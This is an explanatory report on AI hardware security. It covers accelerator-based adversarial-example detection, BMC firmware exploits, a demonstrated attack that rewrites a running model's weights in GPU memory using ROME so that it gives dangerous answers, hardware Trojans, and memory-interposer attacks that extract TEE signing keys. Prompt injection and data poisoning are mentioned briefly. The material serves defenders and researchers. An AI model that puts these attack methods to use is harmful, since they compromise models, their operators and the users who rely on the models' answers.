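A detector is a second program that checks for signs of an adversarial example while the model runs. Running it outside the model's accelerator takes time and may require moving the model's intermediate results off the chip. DNNGuard and Ptolemy, two designs from 2020, build detection into the accelerator. DNNGuard runs a separate detector alongside the model on the same chip. Ptolemy compares the neurons that respond most strongly to an input with the usual pattern for the category the model chose.

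*Hardware Support for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a survey of this field by Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh, describes EMShepherd, a system that uses a side channel for defence. It records an accelerator's electromagnetic signal and looks for unusual patterns, after training only on harmless inputs. It needs no connection to the model, so it could monitor a device whose software the defender can't change.

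Other designs use a chip's imprecision to defend models. In undervolting, the chip gets less voltage than its clock speed requires, so some calculations don't finish in time and produce errors. These errors vary from run to run, which makes it harder for an attacker to find the exact changes that fool the model. In one study, undervolting helped to detect an average of 77% of adversarial examples on one network and 90% on another, across ten kinds of attack. It also saves power. Analogue chips, which multiply numbers through the physical properties of their memory cells, are naturally imprecise and have also made attacks less effective.

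The main objection is that noise can hide a weakness without removing it. An attacker can run the same input many times and average the results, and averaging a hundred runs reduces the noise to a tenth. The attacker can also make the adversarial example stronger. Suppose the noise shifts the gap between the model's top two scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. An altered image that puts the wrong category ahead by 0.5 succeeds in 69% of runs, and one that puts it ahead by 3 succeeds in 99.9%.

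DNNShield found that existing defenses based on imprecise computing failed against adversarial examples that the model misclassified with high confidence. It instead adjusts the noise to the model's confidence in each input and uses that noise to test whether the input is adversarial. The test randomly leaves out parts of the calculation and compares the outputs with that of the full calculation. This is a better use of noise, but an attacker who knows about the test could look for altered images that pass it.

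Using less precise numbers, known as quantisation, doesn't automatically make a model safer either. Islam and colleagues describe several studies in which quantisation made models more robust, but also one in which ordinary quantisation made them more vulnerable because small errors grew from layer to layer. Reversing that effect required a special training method. Most of this research used small image classifiers, so it provides little evidence about language models.

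### Attacks that hardware can't stop

Hardware protection can stop outsiders from reading or changing a computation, but it doesn't help when the chip computes everything correctly and the harm comes from the model's inputs, training or answers.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Encrypted memory doesn't prevent this, because the malicious text arrives as ordinary input. It also doesn't keep false entries out of a database that the model consults. Banerjee and colleagues describe how an attacker could insert such entries through a flaw in the database software, and the model would then repeat them.

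Poisoned training data harms a model before anyone deploys it. Hardware can confirm that the weights in memory are the ones the developer approved, but the poisoned data has already affected those weights. Islam and colleagues found no published hardware defence against poisoning.

A customer can also copy a model by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent this, because the service still has to provide answers. According to Qaiss and colleagues, recovering exact weights through queries has worked only for relatively small or simple networks, usually with 64-bit numbers. But an approximate copy doesn't require the exact weights. Providers can use software to limit the number of queries or look for suspicious patterns. Keeping the architecture secret may not help much, because *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) found that using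 the victim's architecture didn't necessarily produce the best copy. It recommends that attackers choose an architecture that suits the data they have collected.

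## Can compromised firmware or chips undermine a model?

A server's firmware starts before the operating system and can reach the server's memory, so an attacker who controls it can read or rewrite a model's weights without Rowhammer or a side channel. Researchers have demonstrated this on a real computing platform, though only with some of its protections turned off. Malicious circuits inside a chip would be even harder to find than malicious firmware, but nobody has publicly confirmed a case in an AI chip.

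### How a server starts

An AI server starts in stages. The BMC starts from its own flash memory, a small chip that keeps data without power, and runs whenever the server is plugged in. When an administrator turns the server on, the CPU runs firmware called UEFI, the successor to the BIOS, usually from another flash chip on the circuit board. UEFI sets up the memory and attached devices, then loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel loads the GPU driver, which starts the GPU's own control software. A serving engine such as vLLM can load the weights only after that software is running.

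Each boot stage can alter the next before handing over control. Malicious UEFI firmware can change the kernel as it loads, and the kernel controls every program's memory. Security software runs near the end of this chain and gets its information from the layers beneath it, so a compromised kernel can hide files and programs from it.

Malicious code in firmware survives a reinstall of the operating system, which rewrites the drives but not the flash chips that store the firmware. It can also survive when a rented server passes to a new customer. Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware-checking products, tested this in 2019 on servers that IBM rented to one customer at a time. Its researchers changed one bit in a server's BMC firmware, added a BMC user account and returned the server. When they rented the same server again, the account was gone but the altered firmware remained. IBM then began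 reinstalling the BMC firmware between customers.

Criminals or spies have used such implants too. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malicious code that infected the management controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers and wiped the servers' disks. When an administrator tried to update the firmware, iLOBleed blocked the update and displayed a false success message.

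### Secure boot and measured boot

With secure boot, each stage checks the next one before running it. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the code, and uses the manufacturer's public key to check that the manufacturer signed that hash. If the signature doesn't match, the server doesn't run the code.

The first stage has no earlier stage to check it, so the chain needs a root of trust, usually a small program that the manufacturer builds permanently into a chip along with a key. NVIDIA's H100 has one on the GPU itself, as Islam, Tabassum and colleagues note in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators*. An attacker can't overwrite such a program, but the manufacturer can't fix a flaw in it either.

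Measured boot blocks nothing and instead records what ran. Before each stage starts, the previous one sends its hash to a protected security chip, which updates a stored value:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage).

Software can extend this record but can't set it to a value of its choice. If an attacker replaces the bootloader, the firmware records the replacement's hash before running it. To hide the change, the attacker would have to find a later entry that brings the record back to its expected value, which is computationally infeasible.

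Signed measurements only help if someone compares them with the right values. NVIDIA's attestation service compares them with a list of known-good values before a protected program receives secrets such as the key to an encrypted model. NVIDIA says this check typically happens once, at start-up.

That timing is the main limit of both methods. If an attacker exploits a flaw in properly signed firmware an hour after start-up, the record still looks correct. Secure boot also accepts an old signed version with a known flaw unless the manufacturer has revoked it, and someone with enough control over the server may be able to turn secure boot off.

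### Flaws in management controllers

*Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how NVIDIA's own security researchers examined baseboard management controller (BMC) firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which is common in data-centre servers. Without access to the source code, they found 18 vulnerabilities and developed nine working exploits.

Several of the flaws were old and well understood. For example, when someone tried to log in, the firmware compared the user name with the stored name one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch, so a slightly slower response meant that one more character was correct. For a name of eight lowercase letters, an attacker needs at most 8 × 26 = 208 different guesses instead of up to 209 billion, although each may need repeating because response times vary.

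An attacker with a valid username can obtain a hash of that user's password and test common passwords against it on another computer. This leak, publicly known since 2013, comes from the design of IPMI, the protocol many BMCs use for remote management. A firmware patch therefore can't fully remove it while the protocol stays in use. A long random password makes the stolen hash much less useful.

An attacker could exploit a more serious flaw without an account. The login code copied the user's input into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length, so an overlong input could overwrite neighbouring data and make the BMC run the attacker's code. The BMC firmware lacked several protections that most modern software has against such attacks, such as loading programs at unpredictable addresses. The researchers reported that the exploit wasn't difficult to write.

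They then used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change the server's start-up settings, which gave them a command line on its operating system without a password. Secure Boot, the UEFI version of secure boot, was off on that machine, but the team confirmed that the BMC could disable it by writing directly to the flash chip that stores the UEFI settings.

Eclypsium warns that a lasting backdoor in the baseboard management controller (BMC) of an NVIDIA DGX server could let an attacker control all the software on the server, as well as the data used to train models. A model trained on altered data would remain damaged even when moved to a secure server.

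NVIDIA gave AMI detailed reports, which AMI used to patch the flaws and coordinate fixes with its customers. Many other manufacturers use the same firmware, so they had to pass on the patches too. Meanwhile, NVIDIA published its own vulnerability notices so that its customers could act sooner. But a patch protects a server only after the operator installs it, and operators often pay less attention to BMC firmware than to the operating system.

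### Changing the answers of a running model

In October 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration, carried out with NVIDIA, of an attack that started in the infrastructure and reached the model's answers. Lyngaas (2026) reported it for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*.

The attacker in this demonstration needs access to the BMC or to a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor that takes over some of the CPU's work. *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) reports that an attacker who controls the DPU can read and change code and data in the server's memory. The attack also requires certain protections to be off. Eclypsium used an NVIDIA platform but says other hardware is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

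The researchers remotely altered a model's weights, and the model then gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another test, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care (何, 2026, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*). Eclypsium says the attack takes less than a minute and users don't notice it.

Ordinary checks miss the change because they verify the model file, not the copy running in memory. A publisher can sign a model file, as NVIDIA does, so that customers can confirm where the model came from and that nobody has altered it. But the server then copies the weights into memory, and an attacker who changes them there leaves the file and its signature intact. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls this an "integrity gap". Eclypsium's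 own announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), says traditional security controls could fail to detect the compromise.

Random changes to the weights would not produce a specific false answer, but researchers have methods that do. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, used one called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in their laboratory, where a malicious Python module rewrote weights in GPU memory. ROME treats one of the model's weight matrices, W, as a kind of lookup table. When a question mentions a certain subject, a list of numbers k enters the layer, and the output Wk carries some of what the model associates with that subject. To replace this output with a chosen one, v, the attacker adds a correction to the matrix. In simplified form, the new matrix is

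W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any input x with kᵀx = 0, the correction is zero, so the output doesn't change. Real inputs usually overlap a little with k, so ROME adjusts the formula to disturb common ones as little as possible. The model can then give a false answer about one subject and mostly normal answers about others.

Eclypsium may have used another method, but ROME shows that an attack could plausibly take under a minute. In Llama 3 70B, a matrix of the type ROME edits has about 235 million weights, or 470 MB at two bytes each. Even at 16 GB per second, writing the whole matrix takes about 0.03 seconds.

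Stojaczyk and Tinoco explain that security tools built for CPUs miss such edits in GPU memory. Their company, Stealthium, sells a sensor that traces each program running on the GPU back to the Python code that started it. This should help against a malicious software package, but it is less clear that the sensor would catch a DPU that writes to memory directly, since no Python code would be involved.

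The demonstration is more worrying the more often the protections against it are off. According to 何, NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. The usual protection is the IOMMU, which is off by default in BIOS settings, so it is plausible to assume, as the demonstration does, that it is off. A well-run data centre should have it on, but there are no public figures on how many do.

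Eclypsium has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a platform that checks GPUs, BMCs and other components in AI data centres. It has also joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). NVIDIA had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own platform, although it announced a new security platform around that time. Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. The basic claim is unsurprising, since someone who can write to a model's memory can change the model.

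Attackers often have easier options than firmware. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, identifies the host machine, including its operating system and drivers, as the easiest target. Firmware makes more sense for an attacker who wants to stay hidden and regain access after the operator has cleaned the machine. Such an attacker might also prefer a less conspicuous goal than changing a chatbot's views on Taiwan. Eclypsium's report gives the example of making a model write code with weaker security checks, which could spread the damage to every product that uses the code.

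### Malicious circuits in the chip

Secure boot can check only code, so if a supplier has altered a chip's circuits, the chip can misbehave while running properly signed firmware. In *Evolving Landscape of Attacks on AI Hardware and Robust Defenses*, Rahaman, Paria and colleagues explain that a hardware Trojan can get into a chip during manufacture or through a ready-made circuit design that the chip company buys.

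A Trojan typically consists of a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which does the damage. In an AI accelerator, for example, the trigger could monitor 64 wires carrying input data and fire on a single pattern of 0s and 1s. The payload could then flip the top bit of a multiplier's result. The chip calculates correctly until the trigger fires.

Random testing is almost useless against this design, because there are 2^64 possible patterns and trying them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. The attacker, who knows the pattern, could hide it in an image sent to the model. The trigger needs only about 500 transistors, while an H100 has 80 billion.

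*Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (Clements and Lao, 2018) presents an early design for such attacks. Clements and Lao modified small seven-layer networks that classify handwritten digits. Adding Trojans to an average of 0.03% of the neurons in one layer was enough to make the network put a chosen image in a chosen category. The network's results on the ordinary test images didn't reveal the change.

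This alteration is tiny, but it doesn't translate directly to a chip for language models. A general-purpose accelerator uses the same multipliers for many neurons and models, so a Trojan would also have to detect when the calculation it is meant to alter is running. A chip built for one fixed model is an easier target because the attacker knows in advance which circuit does what.

Clements and Lao's Trojan is a research design, as are the multipliers that wear out early and the custom chips that activate a hidden backdoor in a language model. The best-known alleged attack on real server hardware remains unproven. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on circuit boards made by Supermicro, a server manufacturer. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. The lack of confirmed cases is only modestly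 reassuring, because a good Trojan is hard to find and few customers have the means to look.

Chip designers can look for Trojans before manufacture by proving that a design has certain properties or by simulating it with many different inputs. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues point out that these methods scale poorly to large designs. Neither method can find a change that the factory makes afterwards. Engineers can test finished chips at full speed, but they see few of the internal signals. They can also try to break into the chip, but the results depend heavily on their skill. Most of this research is on GPUs, with much less on TPUs and the newer chips designed for language models.

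Counterfeit chips are a more ordinary problem. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that they are entering global distribution channels. Counterfeiters usually want to sell used or inferior chips at a higher price, so a buyer is more likely to get an unreliable chip than one designed to spy. But nobody can vouch for the firmware on a chip of unknown origin.

### What operators can check

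The easiest precautions address weaknesses that researchers have demonstrated. NVIDIA advises operators to put BMCs on an isolated management network and never expose them to the internet. This keeps outsiders and co-tenants from reaching the faulty login page. Isolation is less effective against an attacker who has hacked an administrator's computer or who already controls the server's operating system, which often has an internal connection to the BMC.

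Signed updates make a device reject firmware that the manufacturer didn't approve. They don't help if someone steals the signing key, and unless the device refuses older versions, an attacker may be able to reinstall a signed version with a known flaw. An update can also fail to remove malicious code already on the device, as iLOBleed showed.

An inventory of components and firmware versions helps an operator find every affected server when a new flaw becomes public. Compiling one is a lot of work because a single AI server contains dozens of components and thousands of program files, by Eclypsium's count. An inventory also can't reveal an unknown flaw, and a compromised device can report a false version number. Reading the flash chip with separate equipment is more reliable but too slow to do routinely on thousands of machines.

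Inspection on delivery can catch relabelled chips and extra parts on a circuit board, especially if the buyer has a trustworthy example for comparison. It won't find a few hundred malicious transistors inside a sealed chip. Examining those usually means removing the chip's layers one by one, which destroys it, so a buyer can only check some of the chips and hope the rest are the same.

A cloud provider should reinstall the firmware between tenants and compare it with known-good copies. Eclypsium's *Securing AI Data Centers* (2025) advertises checks on GPUs before a provider leases them to new customers. The check must not rely on the BMC's own report, because a compromised BMC could fake it. Checks between tenants also miss anything an attacker does after the new customer's model starts.

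The periodic checksums that can catch bit flips could also reveal changes made through firmware. But an attacker who controls the kernel can make it return the expected checksum. The check therefore has to run on a part of the hardware that the compromised layer can't alter, and the operator has to be able to verify that it ran there.

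## How does a trusted execution environment protect a model?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a workload from the machine's operator. It also produces signed evidence of which software it loaded, so the workload's owner doesn't have to rely on a kernel or management controller that an attacker may control. In AI servers, the protected area now covers both the CPU and the GPU. It is designed mainly to stop an operator who attacks through software, and gives much less protection against someone who tampers with the running hardware.

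### The gap that encryption leaves

Companies routinely encrypt a model's weights on the drive and when sending them over a network, but the server has to decrypt them before the model can run. On an ordinary rented server, the hypervisor can then read and change everything in a customer's virtual machine. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, point out that cloud providers' usual precautions, such as background checks and access audits, restrict who uses this access but don't remove it.

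A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware to prevent the hypervisor from reading a model in memory. The processor encrypts the workload's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a report on the software it loaded. Attestation means producing this report and letting someone else check it.

### Confidential virtual machines

AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX usually provides the CPU part of the protection. Both protect a whole virtual machine (VM), so customers can mostly keep their existing software. Asad and colleagues say such designs share a similar basic structure and differ mainly in names and firmware details.

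On an AMD server, a small security processor on the CPU die creates a random key for each VM and passes it directly to the memory controller. The controller encrypts whatever the VM writes to DRAM and decrypts it when the VM reads it. A hypervisor that reads the DRAM gets only encrypted data. When the VM pauses, the CPU also encrypts the VM's register contents, which might otherwise expose part of a key or a prompt.

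Encryption alone wouldn't stop all tampering, because the hypervisor decides where in physical memory each page of the VM's data goes. If two pages hold weights, a malicious hypervisor could swap their entries in its page table, so that the VM gets the second page when it tries to read the first. Both pages would decrypt correctly, and the model would calculate with weights in the wrong places. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which VM owns each physical page and which address the VM uses for it. The CPU checks this table when a program accesses memory, so the swap causes an error that the VM can detect.

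The hypervisor still schedules the VM and can shut it down at any time. It also shares caches with the VM and can observe when the VM pauses, so side channels remain possible.

### How NVIDIA extends the protection to a GPU

NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a confidential VM, which runs the GPU's driver. The VM and the GPU have to set up a protected connection across an untrusted server. Gu and colleagues traced how this works on an H100.

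The GPU's security processors first start NVIDIA's signed firmware through secure boot. The driver supplies some of this firmware through unprotected memory, where the operator could alter it, but an altered copy would fail the signature check.

The driver and the GPU then agree on a secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties create a shared key even if someone records every message between them. They derive further keys from this secret, 44 in all on an H100, with separate keys for different parts of the GPU and usually for each direction of traffic.

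The GPU can't read the VM's private memory directly, so data passes through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both can access. To send weights, the VM encrypts them with a session key and puts them in the buffer. The GPU fetches them, checks that nobody has changed them, and decrypts them inside the chip. Each side also counts the messages and includes the count in the encryption. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that an attacker who resends an old message fails because the receiver's count has since increased.

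The decrypted weights end up in the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory. A hardware firewall blocks the server from reading this region. Once one of the GPU's computing units has accessed the region, the GPU also prevents that unit from accessing unprotected memory, where it might leave readable data.

The firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million register positions from outside. About 8% returned a non-zero value with confidential mode off, compared with 0.02% (1,042 positions) with it on.

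Nertney and Mandakolathur add that confidential mode limits the BMC to basic readings of the card's health and switches off the debugging port and performance counters. Programs can start on the GPU only after it has passed attestation. When the VM shuts down, the GPU deletes the keys and wipes its memory before the next customer can use it.

### What is encrypted and what is only isolated

The H100 keeps the weights unencrypted in its HBM, so the GPU doesn't have to decrypt them each time it reads them. To protect them, it relies on the firewall and on how hard it is to reach the HBM inside the GPU's package. The firewall can refuse a request that arrives over PCIe, but it can't stop a probe attached to the memory's wiring from reading the weights.

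Sources disagree about whether the newer Blackwell generation encrypts GPU memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) states that the B100 does, and Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) also describes data in GPU memory as encrypted. Yin and Wang, in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), describe it as only isolated, based on the H100 analysis and their own speed tests with a Blackwell B300. In confidential mode, a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications took just 0.1% longer, though a test of memory access ran 9% slower.

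These tests don't settle whether the memory is encrypted, since a fast enough encryption circuit might slow the chip just as little. Until NVIDIA documents the design more clearly, it is safer for customers to assume that the memory is isolated but not encrypted. This matters most for cards whose memory is easier to reach, such as the RTX Pro 6000 with GDDR7, on which Yin and Wang also ran confidential mode.

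The generations clearly differ in how they protect traffic between GPUs.

| Data | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| In the VM's main memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| In GPU memory | Isolated | Probably only isolated |
| Between GPUs, over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| Possible groups of GPUs for one VM | 1 or 8 | 1, 2, 4 or 8 |

In Hopper's multi-GPU mode, one VM gets all eight GPUs in the server and the four switches that connect them. Other customers therefore have no access to the links between the GPUs, but someone who taps the wiring could read the intermediate results sent over them. Blackwell encrypts this traffic, which makes it safer to divide a server among several customers. Yin and Wang ran two confidential VMs at the same time on one B300 server. Each VM had two GPUs and detected no others.

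The operator still controls the software that divides up the GPUs and programs the switches. A customer can check the GPUs but not this software or the routes it sets, so the customer must trust the operator to route traffic correctly. Encryption should limit what the operator could learn by misdirecting the traffic.

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a third generation, Rubin, which extends the protected area to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA also plans to replace the staging buffer with a direct, encrypted connection between the GPU and the VM's memory. Industry standards for such a connection exist, but Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's drivers for Hopper and Blackwell still used only the buffer. Linux added its first support for the new method in February 2026.

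### From a rented server to a running model

Suppose a company wants to run a private model with eight billion weights, which take up 16 GB, on a rented server with an AMD CPU and an H100. It doesn't want the cloud provider to be able to copy the model.

The company first encrypts the weights on its own premises, then uploads them. It keeps the decryption key in a key service that the provider doesn't control. It also prepares a VM image containing the serving software and records the image's hash. The hash covers only what the CPU loads at launch, so the image must check any program it loads later.

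When the provider starts the VM, the CPU's security processor hashes the image as it loads, and the key service sends the VM a random number. The VM creates a new pair of encryption keys and requests a report. The security processor signs a report containing the hash, the random number and a fingerprint of the VM's public key. The signing key is derived from values that AMD fused into the chip during manufacture.

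Next, a program in the VM checks the GPU. The GPU presents a certificate whose chain leads back to NVIDIA, and the program checks with NVIDIA's servers whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. It then requests a signed report with up to 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings, and compares them with the values NVIDIA publishes for that version. Because this program is part of the image, the CPU's report also shows that the VM is running the correct program for checking the GPU.

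If the key service finds that all the results match, it encrypts the decryption key with the VM's public key and sends it, so only that VM can read it. The VM decrypts the weights in its protected memory, encrypts them again for the GPU and sends them through the staging buffer. The provider therefore stores and transports the whole model without having a readable copy.

A dishonest provider could try to interfere at several points.

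| Attempt | Why the key service refuses | What the check can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Start the image in an ordinary VM | There is no valid report from an AMD processor | That the processor has no flaws |
| Add a program that copies the key | The image has a different hash | That the approved image has no bugs |
| Connect a fake GPU | It has no certificate from NVIDIA | That NVIDIA's design is sound |
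| Load altered GPU firmware | The measurements don't match | That the approved firmware is secure |
| Resend an old report | The random number is wrong | That nothing has changed since the check |

The company can leave some of the checks to Intel Trust Authority, a verification service that Intel offers and that is separate from the cloud provider. It issues signed results that a key service can use to decide whether to release a key.

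The company no longer has to trust the provider's administrators, its hypervisor or its other customers. It must still trust AMD and NVIDIA, which designed the chips, wrote the firmware and control the keys behind the certificates. NVIDIA also supplies the reference values for its own GPUs. Asad and colleagues describe this as trading trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one", although using a GPU means trusting at least two.

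The provider usually runs the hypervisor and owns the building, so the customer distrusts it as an administrator but trusts it not to attach equipment to a running server. This distinction is fairly reasonable, because an administrator can copy ordinary memory remotely in minutes, while a physical attack requires someone in the room with special equipment. But physical attacks do work against current TEEs, and some let an attacker forge the attestation report.

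### Private AI services

In the example, the company wrote the VM's software, so it knows what the hash stands for. A chatbot user has a harder problem, because the service's operator wrote the software and could have made it save every conversation. Even a valid attestation report would then prove only that the logging program is running. The report is useful to the user only if outsiders can examine the software.

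Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple requires the service to use personal data only to answer the request and to keep none of it afterwards, even in logs. Apple publishes every version of the production software and records each version's measurements in a public log. According to Apple's description, quoted by 9to5Mac, a user's device sends data only to a server that can prove it is running software listed in that log. Apple could still release a malicious version, but it would have to list that version in the public log before devices would send data to it.

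The service originally ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of it would also run in Google's data centres, using NVIDIA GPUs, Intel CPUs with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable record of all the Google hardware in the service, and can add entries but not remove them. For components that could leak user data, at least two roots of trust from different suppliers must support the attestation, so a key stolen from one supplier should not be enough to fake a server. Apple also checks the host's software, rather than relying on the confidential VM to keep a compromised host out. It planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

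Researchers can inspect the published programs, and Apple promises them access to live servers in a special research mode. SecurityWeek reports rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for finding serious flaws. Apple has released source code for only some components, and flyingpenguin's blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* objects that outsiders can't rebuild the software from its source and confirm that the result is identical to the published programs. This is a real limitation. Researchers could still find a hidden function in the published programs, but it would take much longer than reading source code.

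Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a lasting memory that works across a user's devices. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that this lets an assistant continue where the user left off on another device. Securing this memory is harder than securing Apple's design, which deletes everything after each answer, because stored memories have to outlast the server and software version that created them. Users therefore also depend on the rules for which future software may decrypt the memories.

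TEEs can also protect a model from the customer who runs it. NVIDIA reports that Dell and SpaceXAI use confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect model weights on customers' own premises. This lets a company offer its model to a bank or hospital that won't send data to an outside cloud, without giving the customer unprotected weights. But it is riskier for the model's owner than a cloud service, because the potential thief owns the machine and has unlimited time to attack it.

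### What independent researchers could and couldn't check

Gu and colleagues examined six routes by which data travels between the VM and the GPU. They found that most of the contents were strongly protected, but that information surrounding the contents leaked in several places. For example, the driver encrypts its commands to the GPU but leaves the headers of the command queue readable. An operator can see when the driver sends commands, and might be able to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder some of them by changing the headers.

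An observer could also estimate the size of a memory transfer from how long it took. In 4,394 recorded transfers between the driver and the GPU's management processor, those of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, but those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The signals sent to the driver when the GPU finishes erasing memory were also unprotected, and an attacker could alter them.

None of these findings exposed weights or prompts. However, weights and prompts travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, and this was the one route the researchers couldn't assess. The relevant parts of CUDA are closed-source, so the researchers could only infer how it should protect the data. The 1,042 register positions that remained readable are also undocumented. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA, and newer drivers may have fixed some of the leaks, but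 customers have few ways to check.

More openness wouldn't remove ordinary bugs. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* describes how Intel and Google spent five months in 2025 looking for weaknesses in TDX. Intel patched five vulnerabilities as a result, according to Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration*. The flaws would have existed without the review, so finding them is as much evidence that the review was useful as it is evidence against TDX.

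The software inside the TEE can have flaws too. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw that one of the security company's researchers found in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for which Apple paid $150,000. In this type of flaw, a manipulated file path can lead a program to a file outside the folder it should use. Attestation can't detect such a bug, because the server is running exactly the software Apple approved.

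Designers can limit the damage from a software bug by dividing the protected software into separate parts. In the version of Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers, a separate process handles incoming network data first, and the software that runs the model restarts frequently. The keys are in another confidential VM that receives no outside input. An attacker who exploits a bug in the model's software would still need a second flaw to reach the keys, and would lose access at the next restart.

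## How have trusted execution environments been broken?

The TEEs in current servers have been broken in two ways. In 2025, researchers stole keys from Intel and AMD machines by attaching cheap devices to their memory. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted a root secret from an older AMD processor using only software. In the worst cases, an attacker can then forge attestation reports, so a key service may send a private model's key to a machine that doesn't protect it.

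### Encryption that repeats itself

A server CPU encrypts its memory with AES, a standard cipher that works on blocks of 16 bytes. Intel and AMD mix the memory address into the calculation, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. However, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext under the same key. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) identifies this deterministic encryption as a major root cause of the recent attacks on memory.

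An observer can exploit this weakness without the key. Suppose a program stores a setting at one address, and the setting can only be 0, 1 or 2. The observer knows that the program always writes these values in order when it starts, and records the ciphertext each time.

| Value | Ciphertext at this address |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9F3A |
| 1 | 41C7 |
| 2 | D05E |

If 41C7 appears at the same address an hour later, the setting is 1.

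Such a dictionary works only for data with few possible values. A 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, which have 2^128 possible combinations, so an observer can't read a model's weights this way. A user's input may be less safe. Shen and Qin cite CipherSteal, a 2025 attack that used patterns in the ciphertext to steal inputs to neural networks inside a TEE.

The most valuable target is a signing key. To sign an attestation report, the processor picks a secret number k for that signature. It uses k a few bits at a time, and each group of bits selects an entry from a small table. A four-bit group, for example, selects from only 16 entries. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded the table's ciphertexts as the program filled it. They could then recognise which entry the program fetched for each group and reconstruct k, which reveals the signing key.

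The signature itself contains two public numbers, r and s. If h is the hash of the report and d the secret signing key, they satisfy

s = (h + r × d) / k,

with all arithmetic done modulo a fixed prime number. Anyone who knows k can solve this for the key:

d = (s × k − h) / r.

A single signature was enough to reveal the key.

### Three attacks on memory traffic

All three attacks of 2025 use an interposer, a device placed between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and TEE.fail only record the traffic passing through the interposer, while Battering RAM changes that traffic so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory.

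Such an alias lets an attacker reach protected memory through an address the CPU doesn't guard. The attacker can copy ciphertext and put it back later, and the CPU accepts the old data because it still decrypts correctly at that address. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) had already created aliases with about $10 of equipment and one-time access to a memory module, by making the module report twice its real size. Chip makers responded by checking for aliases at start-up, but Battering RAM's interposer creates its alias only after that check.

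The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks worked against Intel's SGX, an older TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. The costs in the table come from The Hacker News (2025) and Chuang and colleagues, and the list of affected processors comes from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025).

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Device | Passive | Active | Passive |
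| Cost | About $1,000 | Under $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | Physical access to the server | Limited physical access to the circuit board | Physical access and control of the operating system |
| Processors | Third-generation Intel Xeon (SGX) | Third-generation Intel Xeon (SGX), AMD processors with SEV | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 (SGX, TDX), AMD Zen 5 (SEV-SNP) |
| Secret | SGX attestation key | Contents of SGX memory, including attestation keys | Intel key that certifies attestation keys; signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |

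The low cost matters because defenders of TEEs had argued that such attacks needed a laboratory. Earlier work put the price of the equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

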